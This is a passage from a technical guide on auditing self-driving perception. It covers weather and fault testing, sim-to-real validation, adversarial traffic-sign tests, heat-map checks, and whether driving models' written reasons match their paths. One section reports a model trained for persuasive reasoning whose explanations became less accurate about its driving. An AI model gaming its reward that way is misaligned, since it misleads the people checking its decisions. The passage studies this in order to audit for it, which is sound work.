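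A single number, such as rain intensity or visibility in fog, does not by itself specify droplet sizes. In a standard formula that *Learning from Rendering* uses, the number of raindrops per cubic metre with diameter D (in metres) is proportional to exp(−4,100 × I^(−0.21) × D), where I is the intensity in millimetres per hour. When the intensity rises tenfold, the number of drops and their average diameter each grow by a factor of only 10^0.21, or about 1.6. An image filter that just draws ten times as many drops therefore simulates heavy rain incorrectly. For fog, *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) compares LiDAR simulations that model the droplets with simulations based on visibility alone. Detection scores differed clearly in strong fog but were similar in moderate fog.

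### Sweeping severity to find the limit

For each disturbance, the auditor then proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a range that extends somewhat beyond the limit of the operational design domain.
2. Simulate the scenario at evenly spaced strengths across the range, with all other conditions fixed.
3. Find the two strengths between which performance crosses the threshold, and add finer steps there.
4. Test on a real vehicle on both sides of the crossing and at the required limit itself.

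Take the rain requirement above. At 50 km/h on a wet road, a car that starts to brake one second after detecting the pedestrian needs 31.4 metres to stop. The auditor simulates many runs at each intensity and records the distance at first detection. These results are invented:

| Rain (mm/h) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average detection distance (m) | 62 | 54 | 45 | 37 | 30 | 25 |
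| Distance that 95% of runs exceed (m) | 55 | 47 | 39 | 33 | 27 | 22 |

The average crosses 31.4 metres at about 38 mm/h, but roughly half the runs fail at that intensity. The values in the second row cross 31.4 metres at about 33 mm/h, so the simulated car meets the requirement by a small margin.

Suppose the real car detects the pedestrian 4 metres later than the simulated one at every rain intensity. Both cars pass at 20 mm/h and fail at 40 mm/h, so an auditor who compared only verdicts would see no difference. But the real car's limit is about 26 mm/h, so it fails its requirement. The auditor should also compare the measured distances. This takes fewer real runs, because a few can reveal a shift of 4 metres, while showing a 95% pass rate directly takes 59 runs without a failure.

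*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) similarly ties simulated tests to a driving threshold. The network had to recognise a stop sign with a confidence of at least 0.75 by the time the car was 25.55 metres away, its stopping distance. Of the weather settings, fog density and the height of the sun affected recognition most. In one case, a parked ambulance partly hid the sign, and confidence was still close to zero at that distance.

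Performance may not decline steadily as a disturbance grows stronger, so the auditor should test across the whole range of strengths before testing any part of it in finer steps. Disturbances can also occur together, such as rain and darkness. Five disturbances at five strengths each make 25 single tests, 250 combinations of two and 3,125 combinations of all five. Simulating all 250 pairs is usually feasible, and the pairs with the worst results are good candidates for track tests.

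### Ways to produce the disturbance

| Method | How the auditor sets severity | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image filter | A program setting, often without a physical unit | Fast and repeatable on any image | Often ignores how far away objects are |
| Physical sensor model | Millimetres per hour or metres of visibility | Can treat several sensors consistently | Omits every effect that nobody modelled |
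| Generative editing | Usually a written instruction or an example image | Can add puddles, reflections and snow on roofs | Can change or remove road users |
| Rain or fog chamber | Water flow, checked with instruments | Real sensors and real water | Small area, and drops that may differ from natural ones |
| Real weather | Measurement during the test | Nothing is artificial | Nobody can schedule or repeat it |

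Filters are the most common choice in research on driving software, but their severity scales need care. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, collected 38 kinds of image change from earlier work and kept 32. They strengthened each filter until a person could no longer make out the scene, took the level just before that as the maximum and divided the range into five steps. "Fog, level 3" therefore does not correspond to a visibility distance in metres. The researchers excluded generative methods, partly because these exaggerated textures and shifted colours. They also dropped a blur filter that took 96 milliseconds per image, because the faster of their two simulators produced a new image every 33 milliseconds and the delay could have caused failures by itself in a closed-loop test.

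Physical models solve the problem of units but can cover the sensors unevenly. *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated dataset, applies three calibrated fog densities to camera and LiDAR but leaves radar unchanged. Leaving radar unchanged is reasonable for fog but would overstate a radar's performance in heavy rain. The dataset's developers advise checking any result on real measurements before applying it to real fog.

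Real weather provides that check, but data are scarce. Foggy Driving, a public dataset, contains 101 real images, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026). If a classifier got 81 of 101 independent images right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from 71% to 87%. Real recordings also rarely include the visibility, so auditors who test in real fog should measure it with a visibility meter. For the same reason, *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) uses synthetic fog with visibilities of 75, 50 and 30 metres to find where perception starts to degrade.

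### Checking the rain on a test track

Artificial rain looks like an easy compromise, but the intensity that reaches the sensor can differ greatly from the setting. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, cite measurements at two European facilities:

| Facility | Setting (mm/h) | Measured average (mm/h) |
|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA, outdoor | 10 / 25 / 50 | 8.7 / 17.4 / 31.2 |
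| PAVIN, fog and rain platform | 17 / 50 / 101 / 175 | 19 / 39 / 83 / 139 |

The neighbouring values suggest that a setting of 30 at the first facility would produce only about 20 mm/h. The hypothetical car with a real limit of 26 mm/h would therefore pass there and be certified in the report for 30 mm/h.

The rain that reaches a car also depends on the car's position. Xia and colleagues measured rain at 45 points under one group of nozzles, in an area 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long. On the setting labelled drizzle, the average intensity along different straight paths ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 mm/h. Many drops were smaller and slower than in natural rain. Even the two paths the researchers preferred scored only 0.43 and 0.46 for similarity to natural raindrops, where 1 is a perfect match.

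Changing nozzles can even reverse a trend. In one experiment, the number of LiDAR points on a target fell as the rain grew heavier but partly recovered at 120 mm/h, and the experimenters attributed the recovery to different nozzles and drops. An auditor should therefore measure and report rain intensity and drop sizes along the car's actual path instead of reporting the setting.

It also helps to compare the sensor's response in the test with its response in natural rain. Xia and colleagues did this with a LiDAR and a dummy 20 metres away, using 728 recordings from real rain as the reference. Those recordings and their year-long library of natural drop sizes both stop at 20 mm/h, so neither can validate a test at 50 or 80 mm/h.

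The fog in a test chamber clears by itself. In the French chamber that *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* describes, visibility rose from 10 metres to more than 300 in about ten minutes, which is long enough for a stationary car facing a dummy to record data across the full range of fog severity. Researchers can also use a chamber to test a simulator. For *SynFog* (2024), they built a virtual copy of a small fog chamber, matched its lights, objects and camera, and compared photographs with simulated images at the same measured densities. Images from a simpler scattering model did not follow the same trend as the real ones.

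### How well synthetic weather predicts real weather

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *S2R-Bench*, recorded about 700 kilometres of driving around Beijing in snow, fog and other difficult conditions. They trained detectors on clear-weather data, then tested them on the real recordings and on clear recordings to which standard tools had added simulated disturbances. The table gives average precision for cars, in per cent:

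| Sensor and condition | Real | Simulated, range across tools |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, light snow | 25.2 | 21.8–31.4 |
| Camera, moderate snow | 9.1 | 15.4–22.4 |
| Camera, fog | 7.9 | 22.7–30.6 |
| LiDAR, light snow | 54.1 | 15.1–33.2 |
| LiDAR, moderate snow | 58.2 | 18.6–33.2 |
| LiDAR, fog | 37.6 | 24.4 |

The camera rows leave out one tool that scored 38.8 in every condition, probably because it does not alter camera images. If 38.8 is the clear-weather score, simulated fog lowered the camera detector's score by 8 to 16 points, while its score in real fog was 31 points below the clear-weather score. An auditor relying on the simulation would have been overconfident in the detector. For LiDAR, by contrast, simulated snow looked far more harmful than real snow.

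The real and simulated sets show different streets and cars. A LiDAR score of 33.2 appears for several unrelated disturbances, which suggests that it is the score on unaltered scans. If so, the detector did better in real snow than in clear weather, most likely because the cars in the snowy scenes were easier to detect. The benchmark is a good reason to distrust these tools, but its numbers cannot be used as correction factors.

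In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) tested five LiDAR detectors on recordings from Michigan and Canada. In both sets, detection improved as snowfall grew heavier. Deleting the points that came from snowflakes raised average precision in the Michigan data by an average of 6.7%, so falling snow did impair detection. But the upward trend remained because the cars recorded in heavy snow returned more LiDAR points. Yang and Bos suggest that snow lying on a car enlarges its surface and scatters more light back to the sensor, but they have not yet tested this. An auditor who simply compared light snow with heavy snow would have concluded that snow helps detection. The comparison has to use cars at similar distances with similar numbers of points or, better, the same parked car before and during the snowfall.

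Synthetic weather is more useful for comparing networks with each other. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested many networks that label every pixel of a street image, a task called semantic segmentation. They measured how closely scores under synthetic disturbances matched scores in real bad conditions across networks:

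| Synthetic disturbance | Real condition | Correlation across networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 kinds | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one score that the other accounts for, which is about 75% for snow but only 12% for fog. Synthetic frost, a picture of ice crystals laid over the image, predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. The researchers conclude that synthetic disturbances are a reliable proxy for relative comparisons. But a high correlation is not enough for an audit, which usually tests one system against an absolute threshold. If every network lost 10 points in synthetic snow and 30 in real snow, the correlation would be perfect, but every predicted loss would be 20 points too small.

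Another reason to be cautious about simulated fog is that, in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), detectors trained only on synthetic fog did slightly worse in real fog than a detector trained without any fog. For spray from wet roads, an auditor can check a simulation against the real recordings in *SemanticSpray++* (2024). In those recordings, the LiDAR returned fewer points from the vehicle ahead as speed rose, and the spray caused false detections. The simulation should reproduce both effects at the same speeds.

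### Sensor faults

Faults, like weather, need to be specified in physical units, such as degrees of rotation for a displaced sensor, the percentage of a lens covered by dirt, or milliseconds of delay. Rotating a camera by one degree shifts the apparent position of an object 30 metres away by about half a metre.

Wang and colleagues' results show how simulated tests can mislead when their units don't match those of real-world tests. On bumpy roads, where camera and LiDAR data slipped out of alignment, the LiDAR detector scored 40.2. With simulated misalignment it scored between 3.7 and 6.8, and detectors using radar scored zero. Most of these simulated failures are probably false alarms, because the tools applied shifts and rotations without matching them to those on the road. For blur, the simulation understated the damage. Real blur, mostly from mist on the lens, reduced the camera score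 to 15.0, but simulated blur, which used random pixel noise, left it at 23.3 or higher.

Many faults are easier to create on a real car than to simulate. On a closed track, a technician can turn a camera bracket by a measured angle or cover a tenth of the lens. The requirement should define a pass as either continuing to drive safely or detecting the fault and then stopping or handing over to a driver within a set time. The time limit matters because a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres if it takes two seconds to detect a blocked camera.

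### When a detector's score and the driving disagree

Many of these experiments scored a detector on fixed images. The perturbation benchmark by Lambertenghi and colleagues also includes closed-loop driving. They applied each filter to a segmentation network and to lane-keeping networks in two simulators, with ten roads and five strengths per filter:

| Filter | Segmentation score (0.66 without a filter) | Roads completed, Udacity simulator | Roads completed, Donkey Car simulator |
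|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |

Without a filter, the cars completed every road. Snow barely affected segmentation but ruined lane keeping in one simulator, while impulse noise did the reverse. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a robustness result from one task or simulator holds in another. Because segmentation and lane keeping used different networks, the results do not show that a network's segmentation score can diverge from its own driving performance. The researchers attributed the difference between simulators to how each models the car's motion, but each simulator also had its own trained network.

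A detector's recall can be a poor guide to whether the car stops in time. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. If fog makes the detector miss everyone more than 60 metres away, its recall might fall from 95% to 60%, yet the car still stops in time because it doesn't need to see that far at this speed. Now suppose the detector finds every pedestrian in 594 of 600 images, a recall of 99%, but the six misses are the first six images after the pedestrian appears. At 30 images a second, they delay braking by 0.2 seconds. The car then needs 30.4 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian.

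*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to sort such errors before closed-loop testing, by calculating how hard the car would have to brake to avoid each missed object. For a stationary object, this is the same calculation as for the pedestrian on wet asphalt. With the paper's reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a car at 50 km/h that notices an obstacle 50 metres ahead must brake at a gentle 2.1 metres per second squared. At 10 metres it would need 16.5, which no ordinary car can achieve. On two public datasets, between 65% and 93% of perception errors fell below the researchers' thresholds for a critical error. They present the method as a filter for finding serious errors, not a substitute for closed-loop tests. An auditor can use it to choose which moments from a severity sweep to rerun with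 the whole car.

### Tampering with signs and image files

Unlike weather, a person can deliberately target a network's weak points. Researchers often test this by altering image files, which takes little effort and lets them try thousands of variations. On the road, however, a camera captures an altered sign at changing distances and angles and in varying light, so a change that misleads the network in a file may have no effect there. In Stocco and colleagues' lane-keeping experiment, patterns designed to mislead the network did more harm in simulation than on the physical model car.

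The effect of an altered sign also depends on the rest of the car. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports tests of altered signs against commercial sign-recognition systems. Some attacks worked every time against certain functions, but overall success was much lower than academic tests had suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems store a sign's location once they have recognised it. If the network misreads an altered sign in 90% of images and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one correct reading in 20 images is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Real errors are rarely independent, and the system could also store a false reading, so this calculation cannot replace a test.

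An auditor needs to test the network on altered files to find out how sensitive it is and which weaknesses deserve a closer look. The auditor also needs to test the car with altered signs on a closed track, using the production camera and software, to find out whether it acts on a wrong reading. Some attacks worked every time, so a low average success rate does not show that a particular car can resist them. A pass covers only the alterations that the auditor tried.

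## Testing whether the system's decisions can be explained

Robustness tests show when a system fails, but not what its decisions depend on. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a system reaches its decisions. Auditors want it partly as evidence that decisions depend on the right features. A classifier that has learned to recognise stop signs by the junctions behind them may score well on test photographs and then miss a stop sign at roadworks. Interpretability can also help auditors find the cause of a failure. For example, researchers traced a model car's collisions to perception by giving its planner the true obstacle positions.

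### Requirement 33: heat maps of traffic signs

Requirement 33 of the German catalogue says that the model's decisions "shall be explained", so that an auditor can compare the trained model with its intended design. Following the catalogue's three steps, Alagarswamy and colleagues first specified what the traffic-sign classifier should rely on: the figure on the sign, its colours and/or its shape. They then chose Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the image areas that raised the network's score for a class:

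1. The program runs the image through the network and keeps the output of the last convolutional layer. This output is a stack of small grids, and each grid A records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each cell of the image.
2. For the class in question, the program calculates how much the score y would change if the value in a cell rose slightly. This is the gradient ∂y/∂A.
3. It averages the gradients over all the cells of a grid, which gives that grid a weight w.
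4. The heat in each cell is max(0, Σ wA), summed over all the grids.
5. The program enlarges the result to the size of the image and colours it.

Suppose there are only two grids, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. In a cell on the sign, their values are 4 and 1, so the heat is 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. In a background cell, their values are 0 and 5, so the heat is −1.0, which the program replaces with zero. The background therefore looks irrelevant, although it lowered the score.

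The team made heat maps for 60 random images of each sign type and inspected them by eye. The most important area was consistently the centre of the image, so the classifier passed.

This result supports the modest claim that features near the centre raised the classifier's scores on these images. But the images are cropped so closely that the sign fills most of each one. If a sign covers 65% of the picture, even a uniform heat map puts 65% of its heat on the sign. Alagarswamy and colleagues suggest that an automatic test could check how much the background contributes. Such a test would need a limit stricter than this baseline, set before anyone sees the maps.

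The maps also show which part of the image the network used, but not which features within that part. A classifier that used only the red ring could not tell a limit of 30 from one of 80, yet its maps might look much like those of a classifier that used the digits. With the usual input of 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 has only 7 by 7 cells, too few to show which stroke of a digit mattered. The phrase "and/or" in the team's specification makes the test even easier to pass, because any feature of the sign satisfies it.

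Finding no exceptions in sixty images also doesn't rule out rare ones. By the formula for failure-free runs, the classifier could still rely on the background in up to 4.9% of images of a given sign.

#### Checking the heat maps themselves

A heat map can look sensible without depending on anything the network has learned. To test for this, the auditor replaces the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first, and recomputes the maps. The randomised network can no longer recognise signs, so its maps should look very different from the originals. If they barely change, the method is probably tracing edges in the image. The auditor can also run a version of this check using a network trained on shuffled labels.

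*Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites studies in which many heat maps stayed the same after such changes to the weights, and cases where Grad-CAM highlighted road edges that the driving network had not used. Not every method fails, so the auditor should run the check on the method and network under audit. A pass shows that the map depends on the weights, but not that it highlights the right feature. Alagarswamy and colleagues report no such check for their classifier.

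### Changing one thing at a time

Simulation allows a stronger test, in which the auditor changes one feature of a scene, keeps everything else the same and checks whether the decision changes. Some of the changes should be ones that ought to alter the decision, because otherwise a car that always brakes would pass.

In this invented example, the system decides correctly in 200 original scenes for each row, and the auditor then edits them:

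| Edit | Correct response | Decisions that changed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees behind a 30 km/h sign become a brick wall | Still reads 30 | 3 of 200 | Pass |
| The sign hangs 30 centimetres higher | Still reads 30 | 1 of 200 | Pass |
| The number on the sign becomes 80 | Reads 80 | 198 of 200 | Pass |
| The pedestrian's grey coat becomes a patterned one | Still brakes | 14 of 200 | Fail |
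| The pedestrian disappears | No longer brakes | 171 of 200 | Fail |

To pass, the system may change its decision in at most three of 200 scenes when an edit should not matter, and must change it in at least 197 when the edit should matter. Either way, at most three responses can be wrong. With three wrong responses, the upper end of Wilson's interval is 4.3%, and with four it is just over 5%. A pass therefore gives reasonable confidence that the system responds wrongly to the edit in fewer than 5% of such scenes.

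In the last row, the car still brakes in 29 scenes with nobody in the road. Ordinary pedestrian tests would have counted all 29 original scenes as passes. The car may be sensibly cautious near parked vans, or it may have learned to brake for vans instead of people. To find out which, the auditor can put the pedestrian back and remove the van.

Changing only one thing takes care. A patterned coat may also be darker than the grey one, so the auditor should match their brightness. Editing can leave traces, which the auditor can check for with a sham edit that removes the pedestrian and puts the same one back. If that alone changes ten decisions, the 14 changes in the coat test are weak evidence that the coat matters. World models make it harder to change only one thing because they generate the whole picture, so a new description of the coat may also alter the street.

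In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) erased objects from real driving recordings. They dealt with the same problem by correcting the objects' outlines by hand and discarding scenes with visible traces, such as the red glare of an erased car's tail light.

As with weather, the auditor should combine the edits that had the largest effects, because a green coat and a hedge may each be harmless alone but cause a failure together.

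### Checking that the same feature matters on a real vehicle

The auditor can make many of these edits physically, for example by changing the dummy's coat or hanging a printed sheet behind a sign. The physical edits should include one that had no effect in simulation, because the simulator may have drawn that feature too poorly for it to affect the system's decision. Alternating between the original and edited scenes keeps changes in daylight from affecting one more than the other.

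The comparison should be between the sizes of the effects. Suppose the patterned coat delays braking by 0.12 seconds in simulation. In ten pairs of track runs the average delay is 0.10 seconds, and the standard deviation of the ten differences is 0.08. The 95% interval is

0.10 ± 2.26 × 0.08 / √10 = 0.10 ± 0.06 seconds

The interval excludes zero, so the coat matters on the real car too, and it includes the simulated value of 0.12.

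Heat maps of matching real and simulated images can suggest which edits to repeat. *A Study on Quantifying Sim2Real Image Gap in Autonomous Driving Simulations* (2023) compared the attention maps of a lane-detection network on real images with its maps on other sets of images. Some of the simulated images had gone through domain adaptation, which makes them look more like real ones. A score of 1 means identical distributions of brightness in the maps:

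| Images compared with the real set | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another real set | 0.961 | 0.976 | 0.989 |
| Simulated, with adaptation | 0.890 | 0.959 | 0.972 |
| Simulated, without adaptation | 0.916 | 0.864 | 0.882 |
| Random images | 0.726 | 0.451 | 0.496 |

Adaptation brought the maps closer together in layers 3 and 4 but not in layer 2. The study's explanation is that layer 2 was less well trained on lanes. An auditor should choose the layer in advance, because otherwise an unwelcome result is too easy to explain away. The scores also come from histograms, which count the pixels at each brightness but ignore their positions. Comparing a map that highlights the lane with one that highlights an equal area of sky could therefore give a score of 1.

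*XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared heat maps for three driving networks trained only in simulation. The baseline network's maps became less consistent on real images. The proposed network's maps stayed concentrated on lane boundaries and road geometry, and the network also drove further in both settings. Three networks are too few to establish that stable maps predict good driving, and the paper warns that a plausible map does not guarantee successful control.

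### Driving models that give reasons in words

Vision-language-action models produce text as well as a path for the car. In NVIDIA's example from Alpamayo 1, the car approaches a construction zone, and the text gives clearance from cones in the lane as the reason for moving left. NVIDIA presents the text from its newer Alpamayo 2 Super as a way to diagnose whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action, and also uses it in safety validation. Both uses depend on the text reflecting what determined the path.

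Alpamayo's design does not guarantee that the car's path depends on the reason the system writes. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) explain in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* that one part of the system writes the reason and another part, called the action expert, turns random noise into a path over several steps. The action expert has access to the text, but also to the processed camera images and the car's recent motion, so it can produce a path without using the text.

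Kim and colleagues estimated how much each unit of Alpamayo-1.5's language model matters for the text and for the path. The two rankings largely agreed in the first 22 of 36 layers and diverged after that. This difference matters when developers shrink a model to fit the car's computer. When the researchers removed 24% of the parameters, the best competing methods preserved driving about as well as theirs did, but only theirs kept most of the model's ability to answer questions about driving scenes, scoring 94% of the original. An auditor should therefore test the explanations given by the version that runs in the car.

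#### Does the text match the path?

The simplest test compares the manoeuvre in the text with the one in the path. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) uses a program that classifies the path's speed changes and steering and checks both against the text. Text that the program cannot interpret counts as a mismatch. Manalu and colleagues used only scenes where the text mentioned left or right, and checked on which side the path ended:

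| Model | What has to match | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Small Alpamayo-R1, before reinforcement learning | Speed and steering | 62% |
| The same, rewarded for good reasoning only | Speed and steering | 53% |
| The same, rewarded for reasoning and agreement | Speed and steering | 85% |
| Released Alpamayo-R1 | Left or right | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | Left or right | 71 of 155 (46%) |
| AutoVLA, on the same collection of recordings | Left or right | 66 of 74 (89%) |
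| AutoVLA, on another collection | Left or right | 187 of 202 (93%) |

When NVIDIA rewarded its model only for good reasoning, the average grade for the text rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, while the text agreed less with the path. The explanations had become more convincing but described the driving less accurately. Adding a reward for agreement corrected this, but a measure used to train a model is no longer independent evidence about it, so the auditor needs a different one.

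For both Alpamayo models in the left-or-right test, agreement was no better than chance. This may be partly because the test measures sideways movement from the car's original line. A car that drives 60 metres round a gentle right-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres ends up 3.6 metres to the right of that line. If it also moves a metre to the left within its lane, as described in its text, it still ends up 2.6 metres to the right and counts as a mismatch. The researchers' examples include small moves of this kind, such as moving around a stopped truck. An auditor should measure sideways movement from the centre of the lane instead.

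#### Does the path depend on the text?

Text can match the path without influencing it, if both follow from the same images. Manalu and colleagues therefore kept the images fixed, replaced the text and recomputed the path. Because any new wording can shift the path a little, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

effect of an edit = shift after the edit − shift after a paraphrase

The shift is the average distance between matching points on the two paths. For scale, the researchers also measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras:

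| Model | Text deleted | Stated decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.005 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |

Alpamayo-1.5's path changes when the content of the text changes, but only about a fifth as much as when the model loses its cameras. Removing the text hardly changes the path. AutoVLA scored well on agreement but responds more to removing the text than to changing its meaning, so high agreement is poor evidence that the stated reason drives the action.

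A large effect on the path is not always desirable. If the auditor changes "stop for the pedestrian" to "the road is clear", a safe car should still stop. The best scenes for this test offer two safe options, such as passing a cone on either side, so that the car can follow the edited text without danger. Edits to irrelevant words should not change the path, as *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also recommends.

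Other, weaker evidence supports the same conclusion. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons and found no change in its path, but they tested only one scene. They also tested 13 models on questions about which objects affect the car's behaviour. The correlation between a model's score and its path error was −0.1, but with so few models the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship remains possible. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found that removing the reasoning barely affected planning scores, while removing data on the car's motion and route lowered them sharply.

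The auditor should also test whether the model's text depends on the scene. When Manalu and colleagues erased the object named in a model's reason, the text no longer mentioned it, but the new path did not always match the manoeuvre described in the new text. The same test is easy on a track. The car drives past real cones, the crew removes them, and the car repeats the run while the auditor records both text and path.

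Developers are trying to make a system's explanations match its decisions. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) takes the reasons in its training data from the internal records of the rule-based planner that produced each path. The training examples therefore give the planner's actual reasons, but the trained network could still learn to produce the text and the path separately, so it needs the same tests. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) checks whether the explanation matches the path while the car is driving. An auditor could use such a monitor to collect mismatches for closer testing.

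### Should approval depend on explanations?

One argument for making interpretability a condition of approval is that no set of tests covers every road. A system that brakes for the wrong reason will pass until it meets a scene in which that reason is absent. The German catalogue rates requirement 33 as highly recommended at all four risk levels, and Régnier and colleagues include interpretability and explainability among the aspects an audit should cover.

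The opposing view is that safety depends on what the car does, such as whether it stops for pedestrians in enough varied tests, regardless of how good its heat maps or explanations are. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) reports an inconclusive link between the quality of an advanced driving model's reasoning, as assessed by people, and its driving. Requiring explanations could also encourage developers to train for persuasive text, with the result NVIDIA measured. Régnier and colleagues note that none of the performance requirements in European type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles refers to AI components, which puts those rules closer to this view.

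The available methods are also immature. In *Towards Auditable AI Systems*, Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues (2022) include interpretability among the criteria for an audit. Based on their own experience and intuition, they rate interpretability, security, safety and robustness as the areas where most work remains. They describe one alternative, a lane-keeping system whose steering network has so few artificial neurons that people can follow how it works. However, a conventional network first reduces each camera image to 32 values, and that step remains hard to interpret.

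One-change tests settle much of this disagreement because they use the car's behaviour to find out what a decision depends on. An authority could require a car to pass tests on a published list of edits, plus some the developer has not seen, without requiring a heat map or a written reason. Heat maps and written reasons would then help auditors choose further tests. If a developer offers either as safety evidence, for example to explain a crash, the auditor should first test whether changing the stated reason, or the object it names, changes the path as expected.

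## Turning findings into new requirements, data and tests

A finding is any result that the audit has to explain, such as a failed test, a disagreement between simulated and real runs, or a driving decision that changes when only a pedestrian's coat is different. The auditor must first find out what is at fault, because each fault needs a different remedy. For example, retraining a network on a simulator's unrealistic pedestrians may make the car drive worse on real streets.

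### Sorting a finding

| What is at fault | Evidence | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The system | The failure recurs on a real vehicle, and the requirement clearly forbids it | Retraining or redesign, then tests of the new version |
| The simulator | Matching real runs rule out the simulated failure rate, or a model disagrees with measurements | A corrected model, and a review of every earlier verdict that relied on it |
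| The requirement | The car does what the text demands, but the result is plainly unsafe, or the text forbids something harmless | A rewritten requirement, and new verdicts under it |
| The list of conditions | The failure depends on something that neither the operational design domain nor the test plan mentions | A narrower domain until the car has passed tests in that condition |

A finding can have more than one cause, so the auditor should check all four before closing it.

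A crash in May 2026 shows how a requirement can be incomplete. A Waymo robotaxi stopped when a police officer directing traffic signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, and the car moved off and collided with another vehicle, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). The car would have met a requirement only to stop at an officer's signal, so the requirement must also state how long the signal applies.

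Waymo responded to a problem with flooded roads by narrowing its cars' operating domain. The company reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that, on faster roads, its cars might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. While engineers worked on a permanent remedy, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated the cars' maps. NHTSA records that all affected vehicles had this interim update by 20 April. Such a limit protects people only if the car or its operator can tell when it applies.

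### Round one: a pram between parked cars

Under the requirement in this invented example, a run of the pedestrian test fails if the car touches the pedestrian. The auditor simulates 200 runs in which a person pushes a pram out from between parked cars, then stops at the edge of the lane to look for traffic. Version 1 of the software hits the pram in 36 runs but never touches the person, so it passes all 200 runs under the requirement as written.

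The auditor repeats the scenario 20 times on a track with a dummy and an empty pram, and the car hits the pram five times. The Wilson interval for the real rate is 11 to 47%, which includes the simulated 18%, so the track runs give no evidence that the simulator is wrong. The auditor then reruns the 36 failed simulations but gives the planner the pram's true position. The car stops every time, so the fault lies in perception.

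The car's logs show that the network did not respond to the pram until the person came into view. At a walking speed of 1.4 metres a second, the front of a one-metre pram appears about 0.7 seconds before the person. The car therefore starts to brake after 1.7 seconds instead of 1.0, with 6.4 of the 30 metres left, and hits the pram at about 37 km/h.

Both the system and the requirement are at fault. The auditor proposes a revision, and the authority accepts it before anyone tests the next version:

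| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the 30 metres | The pedestrian steps out | Any part of the pedestrian, or of an object the pedestrian is pushing, pulling or carrying, comes into view |
| Failure in one run | The car touches the pedestrian | The car touches the pedestrian or the object |
| Range to cover | Adults and children, different clothing and walking speeds | The same, plus people with prams and wheelchair users |
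| Criterion | 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs end in contact | The same, applied separately to people on foot, people with prams and wheelchair users |
| Needless hard braking | No limit | At most 5 of 500 runs with nobody crossing |

The separate criteria matter because prams are rare. If prams appeared in 2% of all runs, an 18% failure rate in those runs would add only 0.36 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The limit on needless braking stops a developer from passing with a car that brakes for everything.

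### Round two: what the new version broke

The developer collects several thousand images of prams and retrains the network, which becomes version 2. The auditor then runs regression tests, which check whether a change has broken something that used to work. Both versions go through the same 500 simulated scenarios in each group:

| Scenario and failure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Person with a pram: contact | 90 | 1 |
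| Person on foot: contact | 2 | 3 |
| Wheelchair user: contact | 0 | 9 |
| Nobody crossing: needless hard braking | 3 | 25 |

To judge whether a change is more than chance, the auditor looks only at scenarios where the two versions' verdicts differ. With wheelchair users, version 2 failed nine scenarios that version 1 had passed, and passed none that version 1 had failed. If the versions were equally good, each changed verdict would be equally likely to go either way, so the probability of all nine going the same way would be 2 × 0.5⁹, or 0.4%. The rise from two to three failures with people on foot could easily be chance. The auditor can also run version 1 twice on the same scenarios to see how many verdicts change without new software.

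The auditor repeats each of the nine wheelchair scenarios twice on the track. Seven of the 18 runs end in contact, so the system is at fault. It fails because the people who labelled the images in the new training data had marked some wheelchairs as prams, and the system had learned that prams usually stop at the edge of the lane.

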